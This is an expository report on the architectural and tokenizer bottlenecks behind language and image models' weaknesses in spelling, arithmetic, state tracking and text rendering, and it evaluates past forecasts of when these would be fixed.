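Ordinary training also gives models fairly accurate representations of numerical values. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a method that recovers a number from its embedding almost perfectly in several open models, though OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Imprecise embeddings explained some of the models' arithmetic mistakes, and correcting the embeddings improved accuracy.

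Researchers have kept proposing new ways to encode numbers. xVal represents a number by its size on a continuous scale, but *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) points out that this discards the exact digits. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares single-digit tokens with BitTokens, which give each number one token. The scores below come from one of four training mixtures and are higher when answers are closer to the correct value.

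| Task | Single digits | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Multiplication | 0.797 | 0.985 |
| Division | 0.550 | 0.983 |
| Mean of several numbers | 0.779 | 0.381 |

Division improved greatly, addition did not change, and averaging got much worse. The forecast "a better number encoding will improve arithmetic" would therefore be too vague to score. A May 2026 survey, *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calls number tokenization "a persistent bottleneck".

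### A task that transformers cannot do in one pass

In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and swaps the cups. Following the ball is state tracking, which means working out the current state of something from a series of changes. Tracing a program that repeatedly swaps the values of variables requires the same skill.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why transformers struggle with this. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input. The problems it can solve in one pass therefore belong to a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. A shell game with five cups is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. If the two classes differ, no transformer can follow games of every length in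 one pass, though a larger transformer may manage longer ones.

The proof assumes that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, which is a looser limit than the fixed precision of real models. It also assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which most theorists believe but nobody appears to have proved. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a separation between two classes of algebraic problems, but Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that its methods don't extend to traditional complexity classes.

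The proof's most important limit for forecasting is that it covers only a single pass. A reasoning model can write down where the ball is after each swap, so each new pass has only one swap to handle. The proof therefore doesn't set a permanent limit on products built with transformers.

### Negative eigenvalues

Recurrent models read one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory at each step. In a linear recurrent model, the update multiplies the old memory by a matrix and adds a term computed from the current token. This simple form lets developers train the model on many positions in parallel, but it can restrict what the model can track.

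The simplest case is parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. Suppose the memory is a single number *h* that starts at 0 and stays the same at each zero. At each one, the model updates it by the rule

*h* ← *a* · *h* + 1.

With *a* = −1, the memory goes 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the parity. With *a* = 0.5, it goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2, until successive values are too close for the computer to distinguish. With *a* = 1, the memory counts upwards until it reaches the limit of what it can store. In a larger memory, the matrix's eigenvalues take the place of *a*. They are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks the memory in particular directions, and a negative eigenvalue also reverses the direction.

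The popular linear recurrent models Mamba and DeltaNet kept their eigenvalues between 0 and 1. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved that such a model, with finite precision and a finite number of layers, can't solve parity for inputs of every length. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. To solve parity, a model needs at least one layer with a negative or complex eigenvalue.

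The researchers fixed this with a small change to each model. In Mamba, they replaced each eigenvalue *s* with 2*s* − 1, which stretches the range to between −1 and 1 without extra computation. In DeltaNet, they added a factor of 2 to the update. They trained the models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. In the table, 0 is random guessing, 1 is perfect accuracy, and each score is the best of three runs.

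| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

On parity, both models went from chance to perfect accuracy. DeltaNet improved much more than Mamba on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A second theorem had given a reason to expect this difference. Counting in cycles of three, or of any length that isn't a power of two, requires complex eigenvalues. Mamba's type of matrix can't produce them, but two layers of the modified DeltaNet type are enough for modular addition.

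The theorem doesn't quite match the experiment. Counting up to 256 takes only nine binary digits, so a model with eigenvalues of 1 could in principle have counted the ones and checked whether the total was odd. The theorem rules this out only for much longer inputs. The unmodified models failed on shorter inputs because they didn't learn this solution, which Grazzi and colleagues expected to be hard to learn.

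The shell game with five cups gave a similar result. One layer of the modified DeltaNet fully learned the game when each step swapped two cups, but every model failed on whole sequences of fewer than 30 steps when a step could rearrange all five. This also fits the theory, since such a step can require four matrices and DeltaNet applies one. *M²RNN* (2026) describes work from 2025 that applied several matrices per step and solved tasks of this kind.

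General language ability barely changed. Grazzi and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with the wider range, and the models' overall prediction error was about the same or slightly higher, though the modified DeltaNet predicted code and mathematics better.

### Copying with a fixed memory

Exact copying has the opposite pattern, since transformers do it well and recurrent models do it badly. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the limit by counting. Suppose a model's memory can take |*S*| different states, and it has to copy a random text of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of *D*. There are *D*ᴸ possible texts. If two texts leave the memory in the same state, the model writes the same thing for both, so it can copy at most |*S*| of them correctly. Therefore

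error rate ≥ 1 − |*S*| / *D*ᴸ.

A random letter carries about 4.7 bits of information, so a memory of 4,700 bits can hold at most about 1,000 random letters. The proof holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per step. The limit doesn't apply to transformers because they keep every earlier token available, so their memory grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a small two-layer transformer can copy very long random texts.

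Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than those in training. A transformer with a position code designed for copying stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. Transformers with RoPE, a position code common in language models, did much worse than those with other codes, so performance depended on the position code as well as the architecture.

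The same weakness appeared in language models trained on ordinary text. The researchers gave them a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. When the list had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba with 2.8 billion, although Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than transformers of the same size.

This prediction was correct, but the theorem doesn't fully explain the result. Jelassi and colleagues note that the larger Mamba models potentially had enough memory to store the texts they failed to copy. The models evidently hadn't learned to use it that way. In another test, models had to find a short sequence in a text and report what came next. Recurrent models did this perfectly when they received the sequence before the text, since they could then ignore everything else.

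### Forecasting from proofs

A proof that a design can't do a task supports a firm forecast that models with that design will keep failing on long inputs until a developer changes the design or lets the model work around the limit, for example by writing out intermediate steps. A proof that a design can do the task supports a much weaker forecast, because training may never find the parameter settings that would work.

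Merrill and colleagues tested hybrid models with three recurrent layers for every transformer attention layer. They proved that this mixture can do a task that neither type of layer can do alone, in which a program swaps several pointers and then uses one to look up a value. They then trained small models with and without negative eigenvalues. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the hardest setting, with dashes where they report no exact figure.

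| Task | Recurrent, with negatives | Recurrent, without | Hybrid, with negatives | Hybrid, without | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track 128 updates | Nearly 100 | 22 | Nearly 100 | 36 | 20 |
| Look up one of 128 bits | 68 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Both together | – | – | Nearly 100 | 57 | 50 |

Negative eigenvalues greatly improved state tracking and had almost no effect on lookup, as the theory predicts. In this case, the models also learned the solution the proof showed was possible.

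The results were less clear in a full-sized language model. Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters and closely resembles Olmo 3 apart from its recurrent layers. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49 percent less training text. The proofs had been motivated by code, but Olmo Hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code after the main training run (17.1 compared with 19.6) and slightly higher after a further stage of training (32.9 compared with 32.1). Coding tests require much more than tracking variables, so a proof about that one skill was a poor guide to the overall coding score.

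A proof that a design change makes a skill possible also doesn't show when developers will adopt it. The change to the eigenvalues that makes parity possible in one type of recurrent layer adds almost no computation and has been public since 2024. Yet Merrill and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, which all use that type of layer, left it out.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports that the modified DeltaNet learned to track variables from records of running programs, while transformers failed even when the records often showed the variables' values. It also gives evidence that linear recurrent models can't reliably track a state when its changes are random or partly hidden, because doing so requires repeatedly rescaling probabilities, which is a nonlinear operation. If that is right, wider eigenvalue ranges won't help with such tasks,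 and a sharp gain would have to come from nonlinear updates or some other way of doing the rescaling.

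## Who predicted these gains, and how accurate were they?

Early forecasts about spelling and lettering were based on studying failures, because nobody could prove that a character-blind model must misspell. Between 2020 and 2022, several people said the tokenizer or the text encoder was the obstacle. Most of them correctly predicted that the failures would end, but they were less accurate about how developers would end them and when. Few people named a skill, a cause and a date in the same forecast.

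### Gwern's notes on GPT-3

In June 2020 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, began publishing notes on OpenAI's GPT-3, which was 116 times the size of GPT-2. GPT-3 wrote far better satire and parody than GPT-2, but its rhymes and puns had improved much less. It could define a pun and would try to make one, but the words it chose didn't sound right. Gwern suspected that byte-pair encoding was the cause, because rhyming words may have no tokens in common.

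The blogger nostalgebraist had already called GPT-2's tokenizer "kinda weird" in *bpe blues*. Gwern read the post at the time but couldn't tell whether the tokenizer mattered, since GPT-2 did many things badly and might have been too weak to rhyme anyway. The tokenizer problem was easier to see in GPT-3 because the model's other skills had improved.

Gwern could test the idea without retraining the model, by rewriting prompts so that the tokenizer exposed the letters or digits. Putting spaces between letters made GPT-3 considerably better at anagrams. It failed at acrostics in ordinary text but succeeded once the prompt showed the relevant letters separately. Matt Brockman, another GPT-3 user, ran thousands of sums and found that adding commas to the numbers raised accuracy several-fold. Gwern also cites a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, in which ordinary decimal notation was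 the worst of the number formats they tried with T5.

Gwern also tried to improve GPT-3's rhyming with spaced letters and the International Phonetic Alphabet, which spells words by sound, but saw no comparable jump. His evidence was therefore weakest for rhyme, the subject of his boldest forecast. He wrote that if the tokenizer was the cause, no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, and "scaling will deliver only minor improvements".

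That forecast includes a skill and a cause but no date. The same reasoning would have been wrong about spelling by 2022, when the largest PaLM model spelled almost every English word correctly without receiving letters as input. Gwern argued that tokenization erases the sounds of words from the training data, but it had only hidden their letters, which a large enough model could recover. His claim about arithmetic was better supported, as Singh and Strouse confirmed the effect of commas in 2024.

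Gwern also listed possible repairs, including writing a small share of the training text as single characters. He guessed that 1 percent or less might be enough, which has held up fairly well. Minixhofer and colleagues trained the token-based Olmo 3 further on text that included letter exercises, which made it much better at spelling and editing words. The exercises made up far less than 1 percent of that text, but they were more targeted than plain spelled-out text, so they test Gwern's guess only loosely.

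Gwern's notes came close to the remedy that worked in products. GPT-3 can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so he advised getting it to work through a problem in stages, like an inner monologue. Reasoning models later did this routinely, and they could spell out a word along the way. Gwern had found that spacing out letters and writing out steps each helped, but he didn't combine the two findings into a forecast about spelling.

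### The token-free future

Forecasts that developers would give up tokens have been inaccurate so far. Gwern wrote that it was time to discard byte-pair encoding, since developers could now use more computation. He expected longer inputs to make this practical, reasoning that a developer with room for about 60,000 tokens could use 40,000 of them to switch to characters. Commercial models have accepted longer inputs than that for years, but they still use tokens.

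Researchers have long hoped to eliminate tokenization, as the titles in Gwern's *‘LM tokenization’ directory* show. The 2021 paper on ByT5 has the subtitle "Towards a Token-Free Future". *SpaceByte* (2024) aims at "Deleting Tokenization", and a 2025 essay by Perić calls a world without it "Increasingly Possible". These hopes have no dates attached, so nobody can judge them wrong.

The same list includes *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024), whose subtitle recommends larger vocabularies for larger models. OpenAI's vocabularies did grow, from 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 200,000 by the count in *Reverse Engineering the GPT-5 Tokenizer* (2026). Modal's *What is o200k Harmony* (2025) describes the tokenizer that OpenAI released alongside GPT-5, which still uses multi-letter tokens. A forecaster would have done better to consider how much processing text as bytes would cost and who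 would pay for it, not just whether it would help.

### Forecasts about text in images

Soon after OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in April 2022, Gwern argued in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work* that the garbled text in its images was a defect of that one system. He pointed out that the original DALL-E had rendered text better and that nostalgebraist had produced good lettering with a small specialized model.

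That model went live in a Tumblr chatbot around the end of 2021. According to nostalgebraist's *frank's image generation model, explained*, it was trained on about 407,000 synthetic pictures of text and then on 169,000 real images, and it read its prompts one character at a time. Several months before DALL-E 2, one person had thus combined two remedies that later appeared in products. Switching from byte-pair encoding to characters "might have helped", but a new way of encoding the relative positions of characters "dramatically improved spelling". Nostalgebraist made these changes in successive attempts to get a model working and did not test them in an ablation.

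Gwern considered three possible causes of DALL-E 2's poor writing in images: the CLIP summary of the prompt, the tokenizer, and training pictures with too little writing in them. He also described a test that could separate the first cause from the third. DALL-E 2 was built on an image generator called GLIDE, which can also work without the CLIP summary. If GLIDE wrote much better without the summary, the summary was the cause, and if it didn't, the training pictures probably were. DALL-E 2's users had no way to run this test.

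Gwern suggested that OpenAI could make its own training data by "splatting random text in random fonts on top of random images", and could replace CLIP's small text encoder with an existing language model. Qwen-Image's developers did both in 2025. But no outcome could have contradicted what he wrote about timing, which was that the problem might be easy to fix, or might have an obvious fix that nobody would apply for a long time.

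He has since assessed his own claims in dated notes. In 2023 he wrote that two of them had become fairly widely accepted: that text in images is "simply a matter of scale", and that tokenization damages it. In 2022 he had been less definite about scale, which he listed as the slowest of several remedies. In 2026 he added that Nano Banana Pro and ChatGPT Images 2.0 could write large amounts of accurate text and that people had largely forgotten the problem.

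Liu and colleagues made a narrower prediction in December 2022. Their byte-level encoders had removed much of the misspelling, but the generators still dropped, repeated and merged letters. The team wrote that fixing this would require improvements outside the text encoder, "specifically changes to the image generation module". Later progress mostly supports their prediction, since the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image built larger image networks and reduced the detail lost in compression. But improving the encoder also helped more than they expected, as Glyph-ByT5's developers showed by training a small ByT5 on pictures of letters.

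Liu and colleagues were too pessimistic about character-blind encoders, which they thought would need more than 100 billion parameters to spell robustly. In 2025, Qwen-Image rendered legible English using a character-blind encoder with 7 billion parameters, probably because its image network had learned many spellings from training pictures.

### Scott Alexander's bet

The best-documented forecast of the period was about arranging objects in a picture, not writing words. It is relevant here because Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, named the language component as the cause.

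In 2022 Alexander tried to design stained glass windows with DALL-E 2. He noted that it was "very bad at text", but his main trouble was that it mixed up which object had which property. A request for a woman with a raven on her shoulder produced, among other things, a half-human, half-raven creature. He guessed that "a slightly better language model would solve most of" these problems, and he expected them to disappear within a few months.

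A commenter called Vitor disagreed. He thought the errors came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and called the problem "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would take something like human-level AI. He also reminded Alexander of a 2020 forecast that language models would reach 100 trillion parameters by about 2022.

They bet $100 and agreed that on June 1, 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator available and make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the history of the bet, and the table shows the judged results.

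| Requested picture | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder holding a key | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | No | No | Yes |
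| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

In September 2022, Alexander claimed to have won the bet in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, scoring Imagen three out of five, Parti two and Stable Diffusion none. Imagen did not generate people, so its pictures showed robots instead. Readers objected to this result, saying that the llama's bell looked like something else and that the basketball was orange. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat, and Alexander withdrew his claim to have won.

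Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reports the next round, in which five raters judged ten pictures per prompt. DALL-E 3 got the cat right nine times and the farmer twice, and two of its astronauts came close. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. Chen still expected Alexander to win by 2025. Alexander thought Google's Imagen 3 reached three out of five in late 2024, but he had no judge to confirm it. GPT-4o then drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern, the judge named in the original terms, agreed that Alexander had won. He had himself predicted in 2022 that better language models would fix such scenes, but Alexander needed only three of the five, so the verdict hardly depended on Gwern's judgment.

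The rules make progress look more sudden than it was. If a model draws a scene correctly with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in ten pictures is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

A model that is right 7 percent of the time therefore passes about half the time, and one that is right 20 percent of the time passes 89 percent of the time. DALL-E 3's nine cats and two farmers count equally in the total, although it was far more reliable at cats than at farmers.

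Alexander was right about the direction and the bet's date, but wrong about "a few months". The cause he gave is harder to assess. Gwern had proposed a mechanism for it in his 2022 comments on DALL-E 2. CLIP learns by matching pictures to captions, and its training data rarely includes two pictures with the same objects in different arrangements. It can therefore match most captions without recording whether the red box is on the blue box or under it. An experiment by Saharia and colleagues partly supports this, because in every category raters preferred pictures made with T5-XXL to those made with CLIP's encoder.

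T5-XXL was much more than a slight improvement, since its text encoder has 4.6 billion parameters and Gwern put the one in CLIP's base version at 0.06 billion. Yet Imagen, which used T5-XXL, passed only one prompt. GPT-4o combined a far stronger language model with a different way of making images and undisclosed training data, so its success fits Alexander's explanation but can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

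### What the win showed

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but argued in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that five passes don't show that AI has mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer could have made extra examples to cover them.

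Marcus also tried new prompts. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. It did manage a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee and a red basketball rested on the frisbee.

The new prompts were harder than the old ones, with more objects and with bodies unlike those in nearly all pictures of dogs or bears. GPT-4o's failures on them therefore don't show that it had memorized the old prompts. When Alexander combined pieces of the public prompts into one scene with a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven with a key, GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. The number of details seems to matter even when the details are familiar. A test for memorization would need new prompts of the same length and difficulty as the original five.

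Marcus's objection also limits what we can conclude about Vitor from the bet. GPT-4o passed without being human-level AI, so Vitor was wrong about these prompts, but he may have been right that arbitrary scenes are much harder. Marcus predicted that clear failures of this kind will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. Scoring that forecast will require an agreed definition of "easy".

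### A crowd at 90 percent

In December 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether an image model would win the bet during 2023, to Chen's satisfaction. In *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters together gave this a 90 percent chance, but the question resolved No. Alexander reports that prediction markets gave a lower figure, 62 percent, and that some commenters were angry about Chen's strictness.

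The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasting errors, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 90 percent forecast scores 0.81, the 62 percent forecast 0.38, and a coin flip 0.25. Events given a 90 percent chance should fail to happen one time in ten, so a single miss doesn't show that the crowd was badly calibrated. It does show that forecasters can be right about the direction of progress and still badly misjudge its timing. The crowd could see rapid progress, and Alexander had already claimed three passes, but DALL-E 3 finished one prompt short. The question also didn't specify a cause, so even a correct forecast wouldn't have identified which design change would bring the win.

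### Scores and forgotten failures

The table scores the main forecasts.

| Forecast | Made | Direction | Cause | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern: scale will barely improve rhyme while tokens remain | 2020 or later | Wrong if extended to spelling | Partly right | No date |
| Gwern: known methods can fix DALL-E 2's lettering | Spring 2022 | Right | Several named, at least two relevant | No date |
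| Alexander: a slightly better language model will fix arrangement | June 2022 | Right | Plausible, but "slightly" was wrong | "A few months" wrong, 2025 right |
| Vitor: the problem is AI-complete | June 2022 | Wrong on the five prompts | Unsettled | Wrong |
| Liu and colleagues: remaining errors need a better image module | December 2022 | Right | Mostly right | No date |
| Metaculus: a win in 2023 | December 2022 onward | Right | None named | Wrong |
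| Chen: a win by 2025 | January 2024 | Right | None named | Right |
| Marcus: failures still easy to find | 2025 | Open | Open | Due at the end of 2027 |

The table probably makes forecasters look more accurate than they were. Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome predictable once it is known, makes vague remarks look like forecasts. People also mention their successes more often than their failures. Alexander wrote two posts to announce his victory, whereas his forecast of 100 trillion parameters resurfaced because an opponent brought it up. A fairer method would score everything written about a skill at a fixed date, such as all the comments under Alexander's 2022 post. Forecasting sites partly do this already, because they keep their failed questions visible.

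Gwern's page on GPT-3 dates from 2020, but later edits added discussion of DALL-E 2 and GPT-4, so a reader can't tell from the page alone whether he wrote an apparent prediction before or after the event. His dated notes on image generation are much easier to check.

A correct forecast can also rest on bad reasoning. *2023 Prediction Evaluations* reviews one forecaster's winning and losing bets on a contest for that year. He won a bet on the enlargement of NATO but judged his own reasoning bad because he had never considered whether Finland would join without Sweden. Similarly, Alexander's winning $100 bet showed that a model could draw the scenes, but not that its language component was the reason.

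### From diagnosis to product

The last table shows when someone named each bottleneck and what developers did about it. Xue and colleagues provided the first controlled evidence for spelling in 2021, when they showed that ByT5 beat token-based models of equal size on tasks involving spelling and pronunciation.

| Skill | Bottleneck named | Controlled comparison | Products succeeded | Did they use the predicted fix? |
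|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in images | April 2022 (OpenAI) | December 2022 (Liu and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | Seedream 2.0 did, Qwen-Image didn't, OpenAI hasn't said |
| Arranging objects in images | Spring 2022 (OpenAI, Gwern) | May 2022 (Saharia and colleagues) | June 2025, on the bet's prompts | Probably, along with other changes |
| Spelling and counting letters | 2020 (Gwern) | 2021 (Xue and colleagues) | From September 2024 | No, they kept tokens and added reasoning and training |
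| Adding long numbers | 2020 (Gwern) | 2021 (Nogueira and colleagues), 2024 (Singh and Strouse) | No clear date | Some use single digits, others rely on reasoning or calculators |
| State tracking in recurrent models | 2024 (Grazzi and colleagues) | 2024 (same paper) | No product result | No, Qwen 3.5 and others left it out |

By February 2024, tokenization was the standard explanation for some language model failures, but knowing the cause did little to help people identify the remedy. In *Let's build the GPT Tokenizer*, Willison (2024) recommends a two-hour lecture by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that traces failures at reversing strings and doing arithmetic to tokenization. Seven months later, OpenAI released o1, which could get around the problem by writing out its steps.

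Products succeeded at words in images, arrangement and spelling about two to four years after the diagnosis. These cases are well known partly because the skill did arrive, so using that interval as a rule for timing would be risky. Bottlenecks that someone identified but nobody has fixed would lengthen the average, and they are much harder to find.

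## Can a tokenizer's effect on a skill be known before the model is trained?

Most forecasts of better spelling and lettering began with the failures of a finished model. Inspecting the tokenizer could allow earlier forecasts, because developers choose it before training starts. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) points out that a program can often measure a tokenizer's properties in seconds, while training a model to test it can take days or weeks.

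By 2024, *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* had shown that a tokenizer's size, splitting rules and training text can significantly affect how well a model performs. It was still unclear whether one could tell from the tokenizer alone which skills would change. Three studies of small models, published between December 2025 and October 2026, bear on this question.

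### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models for TokSuite using existing tokenizers, with vocabularies from 259 tokens to more than 256,000. Each model has about a billion parameters outside its embedding table. If two tokenizers share a token, its embedding starts training with the same values in both models. Each model is named after its tokenizer, so "ByT5" here means a new model that shares only its tokenizer with the original ByT5.

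Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so ByT5 was trained on only about a fifth as much text as Gemma 2. Matching the amount of text would have required almost five times as many training steps for ByT5, and the number of steps also strongly affects performance. Altıntaş and colleagues did train four of the models on equal amounts of text. The amount of text affected accuracy on ordinary questions but did not explain the differences in robustness, the study's main subject.

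Robustness here means still getting the answer right when the text is altered. The main test starts from 40 easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", in five languages. Native speakers then added misspellings, typed Turkish as if on an English keyboard, replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, and so on. The score is the share of the original accuracy that a model loses:

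loss = (original accuracy − accuracy on altered text) / original accuracy.

A model that falls from 80 to 60 percent has therefore lost 25 percent. The table gives the losses for six of the models.

| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Typos and other noise, other languages | Decorative characters | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8 | 18 | 51 | 17 |
| ByT5 | 4 | 18 | 53 | 22 |
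| XGLM | 10 | 22 | 11 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 | 55 | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | 24 | 59 | 26 |
| Tekken | 18 | 21 | 54 | 27 |
| Average of all 14 | 11 | 21 | 53 | 24 |

TokenMonster did best overall, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and was built entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it did well because it is consistent. Unlike many tokenizers, it treats "hello" the same with or without a space before it. However, it was less accurate than other models on the unaltered questions.

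ByT5 lost the least accuracy on English errors. It reads bytes, so a typo changes only one or two of its inputs, whereas an ordinary tokenizer may break the misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces. But on average ByT5 lost as much accuracy as each of three models with multi-letter tokens, so its advantage was mostly limited to English errors.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters to test whether larger models would be more robust. Accuracy fell by 26, 26 and 22 percent on the altered questions, even though the larger models answered more of the original questions correctly. Much larger models from other developers, trained for far longer, were only modestly more robust. The team concludes that the tokenizer matters more to robustness than size or training.

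That is true of TokenMonster but doubtful for the rest. The other 13 tokenizers range from 22 to 27 percent, a gap about as large as the improvement from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The size experiment also used only one tokenizer, so it shows that the weakness persists in larger models, but not whether the tokenizers would keep the same ranking.

### Place values and syntax trees

TokSuite's tokenizers differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell which property helped. Meister therefore trained 44 new tokenizers, nearly all with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens. They varied in the vocabulary-building algorithm, the training text, and the rules that first split text into chunks that no token may cross. Adding the tokenizers of Llama 3 and Mistral Nemo made 46 configurations, each used to train a model with 1.27 billion parameters. The public collection, *Tokenizer ablations*,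 contains 220 models, including smaller ones.

Digit-boundary alignment, one of two new measures from Meister that target particular skills, compares where a tokenizer splits a number with where people put commas. In 1234567, the correct splits come after the 1 and the 4. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits after the 3 and the 6, so it scores 0. One that uses single digits makes both correct splits but also four unnecessary ones, so it scores 0.5 out of 1. The measure penalizes single-digit tokens even though they helped in earlier arithmetic experiments.

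Syntax-tree alignment applies to computer code, which software can break down into a tree whose smallest parts are names, keywords, operators and brackets. The measure is the share of these parts that begin and end exactly where tokens do. For example, print(x) has four parts: "print", "(", "x" and ")". If the tokenizer joins "(x" into one token, neither the opening bracket nor the "x" lines up, so the score is 50 percent.

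Models of this size couldn't write working programs or solve mathematics problems after training mostly on ordinary text. Meister therefore trained a second set of models on half mathematics and half code, using some of the same tokenizers. She then used rank correlations, which show how closely two orderings agree, to compare 14 measures with seven outcomes.

The strongest correlation, −0.80, was between how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary and the model's bits per byte, which is its total prediction error divided by the text's length in bytes. This helps predict average performance, but not which skill a tokenizer will affect. Only syntax-tree alignment correlated significantly (0.61) with the share of problems solved on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

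Digit alignment predicted mathematics scores less well. In each of two pairs, the tokenizers differed only in whether they grouped digits from the left or the right. Grouping from the right raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 19.8 to 23.4 percent in one pair and from 20.8 to 22.4 percent in the other. But the highest accuracy, 24.1 percent, came from a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits and has a low alignment score. School problems rarely involve long numbers, and the direction of grouping makes no difference to numbers of up to three digits.

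### Correlations with another cause

Digit alignment had a correlation of −0.51 with scores on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical English sentences to ungrammatical ones. Models whose tokenizers cut numbers in the right places therefore tended to do worse on grammar. There is no obvious reason why cutting numbers well would cause this, and Meister shows that it probably doesn't.

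Five of the tokenizers came from an algorithm called UnigramLM, which starts with a large vocabulary and removes the least useful tokens. All five ended up with single-digit tokens and so had the same low alignment score, and the models trained with them had some of the best grammar scores. The correlation mainly reflects the difference between UnigramLM and the other algorithms. Another measure, how often tokenizers split the names in computer code, had a correlation of 0.53 with prediction error on ordinary text, but −0.03 among the 19 tokenizers that used plain byte-pair encoding.

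The correlation between syntax-tree alignment and MBPP also had a different explanation, which was how tokenizers handle line breaks. Some tokenizers have tokens that join a punctuation mark to the line break after it. Models with such tokenizers solved 7.5 percent of MBPP problems on average, compared with 22.6 percent for the others. When Meister accounted for the number of tokens containing a line break, the correlation fell from 0.65 in a slightly larger group of tokenizers to 0.26 and was no longer statistically significant.

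The best evidence comes from two tokenizers built with the MinGram algorithm, which differ only in whether tokens may cross line breaks. The table also shows two UnigramLM tokenizers, which differ in their whole set of splitting rules. HumanEval is another set of Python problems. All columns except the first give the percentage of problems solved.

| Tokenizer | Syntax-tree alignment | MBPP | HumanEval | GSM8K |
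|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinGram, tokens may cross line breaks | 0.748 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| MinGram, tokens stop at line breaks | 0.748 | 21.6 | 15.2 | 23.5 |
| UnigramLM, splitting rules like GPT-4o's | 0.724 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 18.7 |
| UnigramLM, splitting rules like Claude's | 0.794 | 22.2 | 14.6 | 16.5 |

The two MinGram tokenizers have nearly the same syntax-tree alignment, so alignment can't explain the 20-point gap between them on MBPP. Some of the gap could be luck, because retraining the same configuration from a different random start typically moved the MBPP score by about 6 points. Given the pattern across the other tokenizers, luck probably doesn't explain all of it. The gain is not abrupt in this report's sense, since even the better model failed most of the problems.

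The HumanEval score fell slightly, so the tokenizer did not make the model better at Python in general. A forecast of "better coding" based on the change in line breaks would have been right on only one of the two tests.

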